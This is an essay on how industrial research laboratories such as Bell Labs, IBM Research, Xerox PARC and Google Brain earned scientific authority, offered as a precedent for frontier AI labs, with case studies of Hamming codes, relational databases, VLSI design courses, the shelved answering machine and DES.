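# Bell Labs, IBM Research, Xerox PARC and Google Brain as precedents for the scientific authority of frontier AI labs

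## What does a laboratory's reputation add to a scientific claim?

An industrial research laboratory is one that a company owns and funds, and its staff do science as well as product development. Bell Labs, IBM Research, Xerox PARC and Google Brain are among the best known. Scientists and engineers elsewhere adopted much of their work, and came to treat a laboratory's name as a reason to take its new results seriously.

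Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now hold a similar position in research on AI safety. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff develop methods meant to make AI systems behave as intended, or to reveal when they do not. The companies publish much of this work themselves, in web posts, technical reports and system cards, which are developers' own reports on a model's capabilities, tests and risks, issued with the model. Readers often accept the findings before anyone outside the company has checked them. Prestige-based legitimacy is the acceptance of a claim because of who issued it, before or without an independent check. The older laboratories had it too, and enough time has passed to see what became of their claims.

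### The laboratories

The American telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up Bell Labs in 1925. It passed to Lucent in 1996, and the Finnish firm Nokia has owned it since 2016. Nokia (2025) credits its researchers with the transistor, the solar cell, the laser and founding work in information theory, and counts ten Nobel Prizes. In *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019) list fourteen laureates, counting people rather than prizes. They report that Bell Labs had a staff of 15,000 in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with doctorates.

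IBM Research began in 1945 as a small laboratory at Columbia University. It became a separate division of the company in 1956 and opened its present headquarters at Yorktown Heights in 1961. Its staff invented the hard disk drive and DRAM, the memory chip in most computers. IBM also credits them with the relational database and the scanning tunneling microscope, and reports six Nobel Prizes and more than 110,000 scientific publications.

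Xerox, the copier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. PARC's researchers built the Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical screen, along with Ethernet networking and the first laser printer. Xerox made PARC an independent company in 2002 and donated it to SRI, a nonprofit research institute, in 2023. PARC's research group then became SRI's Future Concepts division.

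Google Brain started in 2011 inside X, Google's unit for experimental projects. According to Google DeepMind, the team produced TensorFlow and JAX, two free software tools for building neural networks, and in 2017 invented the Transformer, the network design used in almost all large language models. In April 2023, Google merged Brain with its other AI laboratory, DeepMind, to form Google DeepMind.

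DeepMind was founded in 2010 and made its name with AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was founded in 2015. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, emerged in 2021 with many former OpenAI employees, according to *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023). Anthropic (2026) describes itself as an AI safety and research company. Both it and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explains is for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (Euronews, 2026).

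Each of the four older laboratories was a department of a larger firm, which funded it with revenue from telephone calls, computers, copiers or advertising. At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, the laboratory and the firm are the same organization.

### What reports and reviews can establish

An in-house report is a scientific document that a laboratory issues through its own journal, report series or website. Bell Labs had the *Bell System Technical Journal*, and AI labs have their research pages. Publication in this form shows that the company was willing to put its name to the text, but not whether anyone tested the contents.

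Papers from a corporate laboratory have usually passed internal review, in which colleagues and managers check a paper and approve it before release. Unlike most outsiders, these reviewers know the apparatus, can look at the raw data, and can question the author in person. But they share an employer with the author, and a manager may be reading for trade secrets more than for errors. Outsiders seldom see the comments or learn which papers failed.

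In peer review, outside experts chosen by a journal or conference judge whether a paper's method suits its question, whether its conclusions follow and whether it overlooks earlier work. They generally read the manuscript without repeating the experiment, so they can miss a plausible measurement that is wrong or invented. Testing the result itself requires replication, in which an independent group tries to reproduce it.

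The study by Arora and colleagues illustrates how a paper can gain acceptance without peer review. It came out as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, with a notice on the front that the bureau's working papers circulate for discussion and have not been peer-reviewed. Economists still cite papers in that series because they know the authors and the bureau. They may well be right to, but the legitimacy of these papers is then based on prestige.

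### How a laboratory acquires a reputation

A company can gain some of its reputation at the start by hiring people who already have one. PARC's first director, George Pake, recruited Robert Taylor, who had run the computing office of ARPA, the US military's research agency, and had funded much of the leading computer research of the 1960s. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc’s Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) reports that close to half of the world's top 100 computer scientists worked at PARC by the mid-1970s, but does not say who ranked them. IBM chose Wallace Eckert, a Columbia professor of celestial mechanics, as its first laboratory director, and his academic standing helped attract other recruits. Anthropic's founding staff likewise arrived with track records from OpenAI.

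Working products persuade people who could not judge a paper. PARC's founders swore to engineer every system they built for 100 users. A programming language had to serve 100 programmers without constant help, and a personal computer had to be practical to build 100 times. By the end of 1976, 200 Altos were in daily use. Some researchers at PARC objected that building things was not research, but James Mitchell, who worked there, thought nobody could tell whether the ideas in a system were any good without building it. His point holds for some claims, such as the claim that a printer's design works, which a working printer proves. But many claims about AI safety are that a system will *not* do something, and good performance in ordinary use is weak evidence for those.

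A laboratory's past successes can also lend credibility to its new claims. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the American sociologist Robert Merton described how a scientist might reason on seeing a new paper by someone like the physicist Enrico Fermi. Fermi's earlier papers were important, so this one probably is too and deserves careful reading. The scientist then gets more out of the paper by reading it carefully, which confirms the first guess. Merton also described a "ratchet effect", by which scientists who have reached a certain eminence rarely fall much below it. A laboratory can keep its eminence in this way even when its staff have changed completely. Nokia's press release for the centenary of Bell Labs put the transistor, which a team there invented in 1947, alongside the current staff's work on sixth-generation mobile networks.

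In Merton's strict definition, the Matthew effect is that scientists of considerable repute get extra recognition for a particular contribution, while recognition is withheld from those who have yet to make their mark. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, which says that whoever has shall be given more. Merton found the effect mainly where a famous and an unknown scientist had written a paper together, and where two people of unequal standing had made the same discovery independently. One laureate in medicine said that when readers recognize none of the authors' names, they look at the acknowledgments, conclude that the paper came out of so-and-so's lab, and remember it as that lab's work.

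Merton relied mainly on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. He thought the laureates credible because they were describing an injustice that benefited them. Such testimony makes it likely that the effect exists, but doesn't show how large it is.

Merton saw the same process in institutions. Centres with a record of excellence receive more money, and their prestige attracts the most promising students, who add to the record. Six American universities that awarded 22 percent of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences had trained 69 percent of the doctoral graduates who later won Nobel Prizes. These percentages don't separate the effect of picking better students from the effect of giving them better facilities. A company that can afford selective hiring and good facilities has both advantages.

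### Attention and belief

A laboratory's reputation can lead scientists to read a paper and also to believe it. It affects what they read mostly because their time is limited. Merton cited a finding that any one chemist read only about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the identity of the authors accounted for 15 to 23 percent of psychologists' choices of what to read. On one measure of how well physicists knew each other's work, Nobel laureates scored 85 and physicists without any award scored 17. This need not distort judgement, since a physicist who reads a report because Bell Labs issued it can still decide that it is wrong.

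Reputation becomes a problem when reviewers judge a paper by its author's name. Merton retold a story about the British physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name was missing from a manuscript he submitted to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who had written it. The Royal Society rejected a paper on the velocity of molecules by John Waterston, who was little known, as "nothing but nonsense", though it later became a classic. Merton thought such cases held back knowledge, but he conceded that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behave this way, and that most of the evidence was anecdote and gossip.

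Citation counts reflect both the quality of a laboratory's work and its reputation, so they cannot show how much reputation adds. Arora and colleagues show that from 1920 to 1940, papers from American companies drew about as many citations each as papers from top universities, and at times more. Cottier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that AI articles with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without. That could reflect better work, famous names, or experiments on computers that few universities can afford.

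Adoption is stronger evidence, because a developer who builds somebody else's technique into an expensive model will find out fairly soon if it does not work. Cottier and colleagues took the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023 and recorded which published techniques each had used. Techniques from Google's laboratories other than DeepMind appeared most often, and OpenAI's appeared about a third as often.

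### A worked example

It is reasonable to trust a laboratory with a good record, but how much that trust should count depends on what other evidence exists. Some simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows how.

Suppose a claim has a 30 percent chance of being true if it comes from an unknown group and a 70 percent chance if it comes from a trusted laboratory. An independent team then tries to replicate it. The replication will succeed 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 10 percent of the time, by luck or error, if it is false. A success is therefore nine times as likely if the claim is true, so by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine. For the unknown group, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, which is a probability of 27/34, or about 79 percent. For the trusted laboratory, they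 rise from 7:3 to 63:3, or about 95 percent. A failed replication divides the odds by nine.

| Evidence so far | Unknown group | Trusted laboratory | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| One successful replication | 79% | 95% | 16 points |
| Two successful replications | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| One failed replication | 5% | 21% | 16 points |

One successful replication shrinks the gap from 40 percentage points to 16, and a second almost closes it. After one success, the unknown group's claim is more likely to be true, at 79 percent, than the trusted laboratory's unchecked claim, at 70 percent. The last row shows the drawback of prestige when a claim is wrong. After a failed replication, the trusted laboratory's claim still has about a one in five chance of being true, which is enough for a reasonable person to go on defending it for a while.

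The result depends heavily on the quality of the check. If the replication would succeed 60 percent of the time when the claim is true and 40 percent when it is false, a success moves the two figures only to 39 and 78 percent, still 39 points apart. Outsiders who can only rerun a company's own code on its own data may be in roughly this position, since any error in the data will carry over into their results.

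The starting figure of 70 percent would be fair if about seven in ten of the laboratory's comparable claims had held up. Unless somebody has tested those claims, the figure is a guess. The claims also have to be comparable, because a fine record in semiconductor physics is weak evidence for a claim in psychology.

### Durability and openness

The later sections assess both the older laboratories and the AI labs on how long their ideas last and how open their research is.

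Durability means how long an idea stays in use, which can differ from how long its team or laboratory lasts. Google Brain existed as a separate unit for twelve years, and the Transformer has outlived it. At PARC, Alan Kay's group created overlapping windows, and Robert Metcalfe was one of the two engineers who made Ethernet work. By 1985 Kay was at Apple and Metcalfe had left and founded 3Com, but PARC continued to operate and both inventions remained in use.

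Openness has three parts. The first is whether the laboratory publishes its findings at all. The second is whether outsiders get what they need to check them, which may be data, software, materials or a machine. PARC's researchers built several dozen laser printers from used copiers and distributed them within Xerox and to universities, where people could try the technology. Google Brain's release of TensorFlow gave outsiders working software. The third is whether staff may publish results unwelcome to the company.

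A laboratory can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might publish hundreds of papers while withholding the data behind them, or give away its software and still stop an employee from reporting a fault in a product. The freedom to publish unwelcome results is the hardest to judge from outside, because papers that managers block do not appear in publication counts. Evidence has to come from the company's written rules or from the people who worked under them.

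## How did Bell Labs, IBM and Xerox PARC get their ideas accepted?

Richard Hamming at Bell Labs devised a code that corrects errors in digital data. Edgar Codd at IBM proposed the relational database. Lynn Conway at Xerox PARC and Carver Mead at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) simplified the design of computer chips. All three ideas became a standard part of teaching, but outsiders accepted them on different kinds of evidence. Anyone could check Hamming's code by hand. Codd's idea had to be demonstrated in working software, which IBM and several rivals wrote. Many engineers doubted the chip design method, and Conway answered them by getting students across the United States to design chips with it.

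### Bell Labs: a claim that readers could check

AT&T's Information Department started the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1922, three years before the company set up Bell Labs. The journal came out quarterly for its first thirty years and covered the science and engineering that the telephone system needed. Nokia Bell Labs, which now owns the journal, calls its articles peer-reviewed in *Bell Labs Technical Journal*, a web page about the journal's history. Bellovin, who worked in AT&T's research arm, gave more detail in *Publish or (gulp) Perish*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. He was answering someone who thought the journal was closer to a series of technical reports because it carried only one organization's work. Bellovin replied that it was "heavily refereed and edited", but that the company did this internally.

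He was describing internal review. His message is a few lines long, and he didn't say which decades he meant or how often referees rejected a paper.

The journal's best-known paper, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), appeared in two parts, in July and October of that year. It built on work that Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had published in the same journal in the 1920s. Shannon measured information in bits. A teletype machine that can send any of 32 symbols transmits five bits per symbol, because 32 is 2 to the fifth power. Every channel has a capacity, the largest number of bits it can carry per second, and noise reduces it. Shannon proved that a sender can use a noisy channel at very nearly its capacity and still make errors as rare as desired, by encoding the messages in long enough blocks. *Coding Theory* (Dougherty, 2025), a history of the subject, notes that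 he did not show how to do this.

Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, used to leave calculations running over the weekend on a relay computer in New York, as he told a class at the Naval Postgraduate School in *Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1995). The machine could detect errors in its own calculations. After three failed attempts at a problem, it moved on to the next one. Two weekends in a row, it dropped all of his. Hamming wanted to know why a machine that could detect an error couldn't also locate it, and he worked on the question in odd moments for three to six months, including on rides to New York in a company car.

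Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) gave the solution, with an example in which three check bits protect four data bits. Counting from the left, the sender puts the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit belongs to a group of four positions, and the sender sets it so that the group contains an even number of 1s. To send the data 1100, the sender transmits 0111100. If noise turns the fifth bit into a 0, the receiver gets 0111000 and counts the 1s in each group again.

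| Check | Positions | Bits sent | Bits received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Odd: write 1 |
| Second | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | Even: write 0 |
| Third | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | Odd: write 1 |

The check results, read from third to first, are 101, which is 5 in binary. So the fifth bit is wrong, and the receiver changes it back.

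The first group contains every position whose binary number has a 1 in the last place, the second every position with a 1 in the middle place, and the third every position with a 1 in the first place. Position 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so it is in the first and third groups but not the second. Each position is in a different combination of groups, so the groups with odd counts identify the position of a single error. If all three counts are even, there was no single error.

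Three checks have eight possible outcomes, one for no error and one for an error in each of the seven places. By the same reasoning, a longer code with *k* check bits and *m* data bits needs 2^*k* to be at least *m* + *k* + 1, so ten check bits are enough for 1,013 data bits. Sending those data bits three times and taking a majority vote would need 2,026 extra bits.

Hamming also proved that no code of the same length could correct every one-bit error and carry more messages. The seven-bit code has 16 valid words, each with seven neighbours that differ from it in one bit. Two valid words can't share a neighbour, because the receiver couldn't determine which of them to restore. The 16 words and their neighbours therefore take up 16 × 8 = 128 strings, which is all the seven-bit strings that exist.

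Any reader can catch a slip in the transcript of the 1995 lecture in the same way. Hamming encoded the data 1010 as 1011010 and announced that he would change the fifth bit. The transcript gives the received word as 1111110, which differs from the original in two places. Hamming's answer in the lecture was position 5, but the three counts on the printed word give position 7. The slip illustrates the code's main limit, which is that two errors in a block direct the receiver to the wrong bit. Hamming added an eighth bit that checks the whole block, which lets the receiver detect a double error but not repair it.

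Hamming recalled that "patent troubles" had delayed his paper on error-correcting codes by eighteen months or so. He and Holbrook applied for the patent, *Error-Detecting and Correcting System*, on 11 January 1950 and assigned it to Bell Labs, and the paper came out that April. Marcel Golay had published error-correcting codes in 1949. Without the delay, Hamming's paper would have come out around October 1948, probably before Golay's. The dates fit Hamming's account, but the length of the delay rests on his memory 45 years later.

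Shannon had already printed the seven-bit version of Hamming's code in July 1948, near the end of the first part of his paper, and credited it to "a method due to R. Hamming". He used it as an example of a code that matches its channel perfectly. If noise spoils at most one bit in every block of seven, and the eight possible cases are equally likely, identifying which case occurred takes three bits. That leaves four bits for the message, which is exactly how many Hamming's code carries. Readers had this working example 21 months before they had the general method and the proofs. Shannon's acknowledgement is also good evidence that Hamming had his method before Golay published.

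Prestige had little to do with whether people believed the code worked. Hamming was a junior member of staff, "low man on the totem pole" in his words, and readers could redo everything in his paper. The journal's name and Shannon's mention of the work probably brought it to people's attention sooner. In 1950, Hamming left open whether anyone should use the code. He wrote that very little was known about the economics of error correction, and he expected the first uses only under extreme conditions.

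Engineers seldom used Hamming's original codes, according to Dougherty, because they correct so few errors. Compact discs use a later family, the Reed-Solomon codes. Hamming gave himself too much credit when he told his class that digital music relied on "a Hamming type code with frills". Coding theorists do still use his way of measuring the distance between two words, which is to count the places in which they differ.

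Most results from an industrial laboratory are harder to check. In 1949 the same journal published a paper by John Bardeen and Walter Brattain on the physics of the transistor, and a reader who doubted their measurements would have needed a laboratory to repeat them.

### IBM: a theory that others built

Codd worked in IBM's research division in San Jose, California, and first described his relational model in an in-house report, *Derivability, Redundancy and Consistency of Relations Stored in Large Data Banks*, dated 19 August 1969. In the preface to a later book, he described the report as non-confidential and available to the general public, although IBM kept some of its encryption research secret in the following decade. In June 1970 he published *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* in the *Communications* of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional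 society.

The journal version reached people the report may not have, including some inside IBM. Chris Date was a programmer at IBM's laboratory in Hursley, England, where he and a colleague were assigned to work out how the programming language PL/I should handle databases. He recalled in Redgate's interview *Chris Date and the Relational Model* that he read the 1970 paper among a lot of other material on databases. He got in touch with Codd, and the two became friends and colleagues.

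Database systems at the time arranged records in trees or slightly more general networks. In a tree, a company might file employees under their departments, so a program that looked for an employee had to start at a department and follow the links down. If the company later filed employees under projects instead, the program would stop working, even though the facts about the employees had not changed. Codd expected companies to make such changes often, as their data grew and they asked new questions of it.

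He proposed to present all data to users as relations. In mathematics, a relation is a set of rows that all have the same number of entries, easiest to picture as a table. Users would describe the data they wanted by its content, and the system would locate it.

Suppose one table lists employees and their departments, with the rows (Ada, Sales) and (Ben, Research). Another lists departments and their buildings, with the rows (Sales, North) and (Research, South). To find who works in the North building, the system joins the tables wherever the department matches. This produces (Ada, Sales, North) and (Ben, Research, South). It then keeps the rows that contain North and discards every column except the name, which leaves Ada. Each step starts with tables and produces a table, so users can combine the steps in any order that makes sense, and a mathematician can work out the result in advance.

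The same approach gave Codd an exact way to discuss redundancy, the subject of his 1969 report. If a third table listed each employee's building, it would repeat information the join already supplies. A company might want the repetition because it makes a common question faster to answer. But if the third table put Ada in the South building, it would contradict the join, and the system could detect this by comparing the two. Codd suggested that such checks might help track down unauthorized and possibly fraudulent changes to the data.

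Readers could check this part of the proposal on paper, much as they could with Hamming's code, but not whether a computer would do it fast enough to be useful. A programmer who follows links in a tree has already decided how to reach the data, whereas a relational system has to work out the route each time, and a poor choice could be very slow.

IBM's researchers tested this in the 1970s by building a prototype, System R. It introduced SQL, a language in which users write their requests. McJones, in *1995 SQL Reunion*, credits the project with showing that a relational system could process transactions with good performance. The Register's *Codd almighty! How IBM cracked System R* (2013), however, reports that testers found the system slow but found databases easier to design, load and change. Both accounts can be true, since a system may be slower than the one it replaces and still be fast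 enough. Donald Chamberlin and his colleagues acknowledged the loss of speed in their 1981 evaluation, and argued that it had to be weighed against the advantages of breaking large tables into smaller ones. They had also solved problems that the theory did not address, such as how to translate SQL into machine code and how to let many users change the data at once without spoiling each other's work.

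People outside IBM had more than that evaluation to rely on. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, built its own relational system, Ingres, and companies followed. The Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Plenary 1* (2007), a session with people who had developed and marketed the early products, covered Ingres, Oracle, Sybase and Informix. *The 1995 SQL Reunion*, a record of talks by System R's former staff and others, adds Tandem, Teradata and Britton-Lee. IBM also brought out relational products, SQL/DS and DB2. SQL, the language from IBM's prototype, became an industry standard and the usual way to use its competitors' databases.

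These systems were arguably a better test of IBM's research than a strict replication of an IBM experiment would have been. If a rival can build a working product from published papers, the papers contain what a builder needs, and if customers buy the product, its speed must be acceptable to them. The groups were not completely independent of one another, since some of System R's staff left IBM and took their experience elsewhere. But their new employers were spending their own money and had no reason to protect IBM's reputation.

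IBM's name probably helped Codd find readers in 1970. It can't have done much more, because IBM was also selling IMS, a database system of the older, hierarchical kind, and a customer who trusted the company had as much reason to buy that. The profession recognised Codd after relational systems had been built. The ACM gave him its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in November 1981, more than eleven years after his journal paper. The citation printed with Codd's *The 1981 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1981) mentions his contributions to both the theory and the practice of database systems.

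### Xerox PARC: a method that spread through courses

Most of what follows comes from Conway herself. *The MPC Adventures* (Conway, 1981) is the text of a lecture she gave about a year after the main events, and *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution* (Conway, 2012) is a memoir. VLSI stands for very-large-scale integration, the practice of putting many thousands of transistors, and later millions, on one chip. The two accounts agree on the main figures, but Conway had a stake in the story.

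Conway had no public reputation when she joined PARC in 1973. At IBM in 1965, she had invented a way for a processor to start several instructions at once and out of order, so that one stalled instruction didn't hold up the rest. Modern high-performance processors use the same technique. But the project was secret, and IBM closed it in 1968. IBM fired her the same year, after she told the company that she was undergoing a gender transition. She recalled that her method stayed in internal technical reports, which apparently nobody read.

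At PARC she turned to chip design, which semiconductor companies then controlled almost entirely. Outsiders could seldom get a prototype made. Each production line also had its own book of layout rules, often forty pages or more, which specified how narrow a wire could be and how close it could run to the next one, so a designer who moved to a new process had to redraw the layout.

In early 1977 Conway replaced the lengths in these rules with ratios. She took the largest of the minimum widths, gaps and overlaps that a process required, and called half of it lambda (λ). Every rule became a multiple of λ. Metal wires, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide, and wires in the chip's other two layers 2λ. A metal wire would be 9 microns wide on a process with a λ of 3 microns, and 7.5 microns wide on a finer one with a λ of 2.5 microns. The drawing could stay the same. The full set of rules filled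 two pages.

The rules wasted space because they applied the limits of the most demanding feature to features that could have been smaller. Conway accepted this because the number of components that fitted on a chip was doubling about every two years, and she thought designers would gain more by finishing early and moving to the next process than by making a layout as small as possible.

Specialists in each part of chip design thought Mead and Conway's method was too crude to work. Members of PARC's own Computer Science Laboratory regarded the designs as toys and questioned why Xerox was spending money on them. Some academics saw Mead as a physicist making wild claims about computers and assumed Conway was his assistant.

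Conway decided in June 1977 that she and Mead should write a book. Journal articles would scatter the ideas among papers on conventional methods, but a thorough textbook with good examples would "appear to reflect years of mature practice", as she later put it, although the method was only a few months old. PARC's Alto computers and laser printers let the group produce professional-looking drafts. Conway was the principal author, but they made use of Merton's Matthew effect by putting Mead's name first, since he was a full professor with good connections and she was unknown.

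So they deliberately borrowed prestige for the book. They also tested it on students before publication. Courses at Caltech and Berkeley used the first three chapters in autumn 1977, and courses at Carnegie Mellon and Washington University in St. Louis used five chapters the following spring. The group revised the text after each round.

Conway first tested the method in full in autumn 1978, when she taught it to 32 students at MIT. They spent half the semester on lectures and half on designing their own chips. On 6 December she sent their 19 projects to PARC over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Her colleagues combined them into one layout, a Hewlett-Packard laboratory made the wafers, and the finished chips went back to MIT on 18 January. Jim Cherry's design for a memory that could mirror and rotate images worked completely. Guy Steele had attempted an entire microprocessor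 for the programming language LISP, and it failed only because of three small wiring errors. Other projects also failed, but Conway found the failures useful because they exposed constraints that she and Mead had not specified and topics that the book had left out.

One of the inventors had taught the earlier course, so it was still unclear whether other people could teach the method. In 1979 PARC trained instructors from several universities, using videotapes of its own short course, and gave them Conway's complete lecture notes to use as a script. Conway then promised the instructors that PARC would accept their students' designs on a fixed date and return packaged chips within a month. The group called the project MPC79, after the multi-project chips on which it combined the designs.

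Mead told Conway not to do it. He feared that DARPA, as ARPA was by then called, would take the credit, and he thought each university should deal with the manufacturers directly. Their collaboration largely ended there. Then a senior academic called an urgent meeting with PARC's director, George Pake, to warn him that Conway was "crazy", that the project was unsound and that it would hugely embarrass Xerox unless he cancelled it. Pake told her to go ahead. Conway considered the project a huge gamble and thought she would have to go into hiding if it failed.

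The round succeeded. The designs arrived by 4 December 1979, and the chips went out on 2 January 1980. PARC ran a larger round, MPC580, that spring.

| Run | Designs | Participants | Time from deadline to chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT course, autumn 1978 | 19 | 1 university | about 6 weeks |
| MPC79, autumn 1979 | 82 | 12 universities | 29 days |
| MPC580, spring 1980 | 171 | 15 universities and other research organizations | about 6 weeks |

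MPC79 included 82 designs by 124 people. Sharing the production run cut the cost to a few hundred dollars per design. A prototype made in the usual way cost $15,000 to $20,000 and took three or four months.

Only nine of the twelve universities had designs in MPC79, according to a breakdown in Conway's lecture, and the other three first appear in MPC580. MIT, Caltech and Stanford supplied 58 of the 82 designs, so the evidence that the course could be taught elsewhere came mostly from three elite schools, two of which had been involved from early on. Conway also said that "many" of the chips worked as planned rather than giving a count. MPC79 therefore showed that PARC could manufacture designs from many beginners quickly and cheaply, but it is weaker evidence of how often those beginners got their designs right.

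The method spread fast all the same. About 12 universities taught it in the 1979–80 academic year and more than 80 the year after. Conway puts the number at 120 worldwide within two years. DARPA's managers had found the MIT course convincing, and after MPC79 the agency put tens of millions of dollars into research on chip design. It also paid for MOSIS, a permanent version of PARC's manufacturing service, at the University of Southern California.

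Teaching probably did more for the method's acceptance than anything else, as Conway intended. In her 1981 lecture she asked how one could take methods that engineers considered unsound and "turn them into sound methods". Her answer was to get large numbers of people to use them. This is risky, because people can become comfortable with a bad method too. Students generally trust their instructors, and Conway suspected that most of those in MPC79 had no idea they were learning something controversial, and that they assumed everyone in Silicon Valley worked this way.

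The chips guarded against that risk. If a student's chip did not work, everyone on the course had evidence of the failure that they could not dismiss by citing a textbook. Some of the designs later had commercial value. Jim Clark, a young Stanford professor who had learned the basics of chip design at PARC that year, used MPC79 to prototype a graphics processor and then founded Silicon Graphics to develop it.

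PARC's prestige mattered in a more practical way. The laboratory had the computers, a connection to the ARPANET and a working relationship with Hewlett-Packard, so it could promise chips to a dozen universities. Few university departments could have done the same. Xerox was also risking PARC's reputation, because all of those universities would have known within weeks if the chips had not arrived.

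Student projects could not show whether the method suited professional engineers, who cared more about wasted space and had set ways of working, so companies had to find out for themselves. By January 1981 Hewlett-Packard was running courses on the method at several of its sites, and the computer maker DEC had started similar ones. Merrill Brooksby, who managed design tools at Hewlett-Packard, valued the courses partly because they gave engineers working in different technologies a common vocabulary.

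## What did these companies keep to themselves, and why?

Conway's method spread because PARC gave universities everything they needed to teach it, but companies also held research back. Sometimes a patent delayed a paper by a year or two, as Hamming recalled of his code. Other work stayed secret for much longer. In the 1930s AT&T's managers shelved an answering machine that Clarence Hickman had built at Bell Labs because they feared it would damage the telephone business. In the 1970s IBM's researchers discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers and, after talks with the US government, kept it secret.

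### Bell Labs: the answering machine

The Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen showed the first magnetic sound recorder in Paris in 1900. It drew a steel wire past an electromagnet that carried the speech current and left a magnetic pattern in the wire. When the wire passed the magnet again, the pattern produced a matching current. The wire had to travel at six to ten feet per second to capture high frequencies, so half an hour of sound took at least two miles of wire.

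Hickman's first job at Bell Labs, which he joined in January 1930, was magnetic recording. He replaced the wire used in earlier recorders with thin steel tape and put the magnet's two poles directly opposite each other, with the tape between them. Earlier designs usually set the poles apart along the wire, which spread each instant of sound over a longer stretch. In *Sound Recording on Magnetic Tape* (1937), Hickman reported good results at 16 inches per second and said 8 inches per second was often enough for speech. At the higher speed, a coil nine inches across held half an hour of sound. Hickman told his great-niece that the idea "did not require much brain", in a letter published in Brady's *Clarence Hickman #2* (1999).

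By 1934 Bell Labs had a working answering machine about six feet tall. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*, people who called Bell Labs during six months of that year heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message. The Dictaphone Corporation and other firms were urging Bell to produce magnetic recorders. AT&T nevertheless abandoned commercial development and did not offer customers an answering machine for another 17 years.

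The historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook and the managers' memoranda in the company's archives and described them in *Technology and Culture* in 1993. Saunders and Levine summarize the reasons he found in *Better, Faster, Cheaper* (2004), a study of how companies suppress technology. Managers thought that business people would stop negotiating by telephone if the other party might be recording them, and that callers would avoid illegal or immoral subjects. Wiretapping was legal, so customers already worried about privacy. If people used the telephone less, AT&T would fall short of universal service, its aim of connecting everyone. The company also wanted to keep other firms' devices off its lines, and knew that entering new markets could attract antitrust regulators.

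In 1930, when Hickman had only just arrived and had not yet built his machine, an AT&T executive wrote that a reasonable chance of a recorder being on the line would "greatly restrict the use of the telephone".

The memoranda are good evidence of what the managers feared, because the managers were writing to each other and not to the public, but they don't show that the managers were right. Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, calls the fear delusional, since people went on using telephones after recorders became common, but AT&T's managers didn't have that evidence in 1934. Clark's discovery also doesn't show how well the machine would have sold. Saunders and Levine did not try to judge whether the technologies in their study were superior or marketable.

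AT&T published Hickman's recording method but kept quiet about its decision to shelve the product and its reasons for doing so. Wu goes too far when he writes that the company concealed Hickman's research for more than sixty years. Hickman's 1937 paper appeared in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, with diagrams and measurements that a competent engineer could have used. Its reading list included an article he had written for the company's magazine in 1933. Anyone who telephoned Bell Labs at the right time could have heard the answering machine.

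AT&T hardly needed to hide the method, because it controlled the telephone lines. According to the website Recording History, the company and its federal regulator for some years forbade answering machines made by other firms. The same site reports that in 1936 AT&T introduced a way to forward calls to live answering services. Its managers evidently knew that customers wanted to receive messages, and preferred to deliver them without a recording.

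AT&T could not stop work on magnetic recording elsewhere. The German company AEG introduced its Magnetophon in Berlin in 1935, according to the Computer History Museum's *1935: Audio recorder uses low-cost magnetic tape*. The machine used coated plastic tape, which was cheaper than Hickman's steel tape. Wu writes that magnetic tape eventually reached the United States mainly through German imports. Saunders and Levine instead emphasize the American recorders that two other organizations developed for the military during the Second World War. On either account, AT&T's competitors gained the market.

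### IBM: the Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. A thief who intercepted an unprotected message authorizing a withdrawal could resend it until the machine was empty. IBM designed a cipher and submitted it to the National Bureau of Standards, which wanted one for unclassified government data. The bureau published the complete algorithm in 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks came to depend on.

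DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key. In each of sixteen rounds, it combines half of the block with bits from the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. It then uses the output to alter the other half. The S-boxes provide most of the security, because every other step is simple enough to undo with ordinary algebra.

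The bureau published the S-boxes but not the rules IBM had used to choose their contents. Coppersmith, who had worked on the design, finally disclosed those rules in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), published in IBM's own research journal. The team had known since 1974 about the attack now called differential cryptanalysis and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it.

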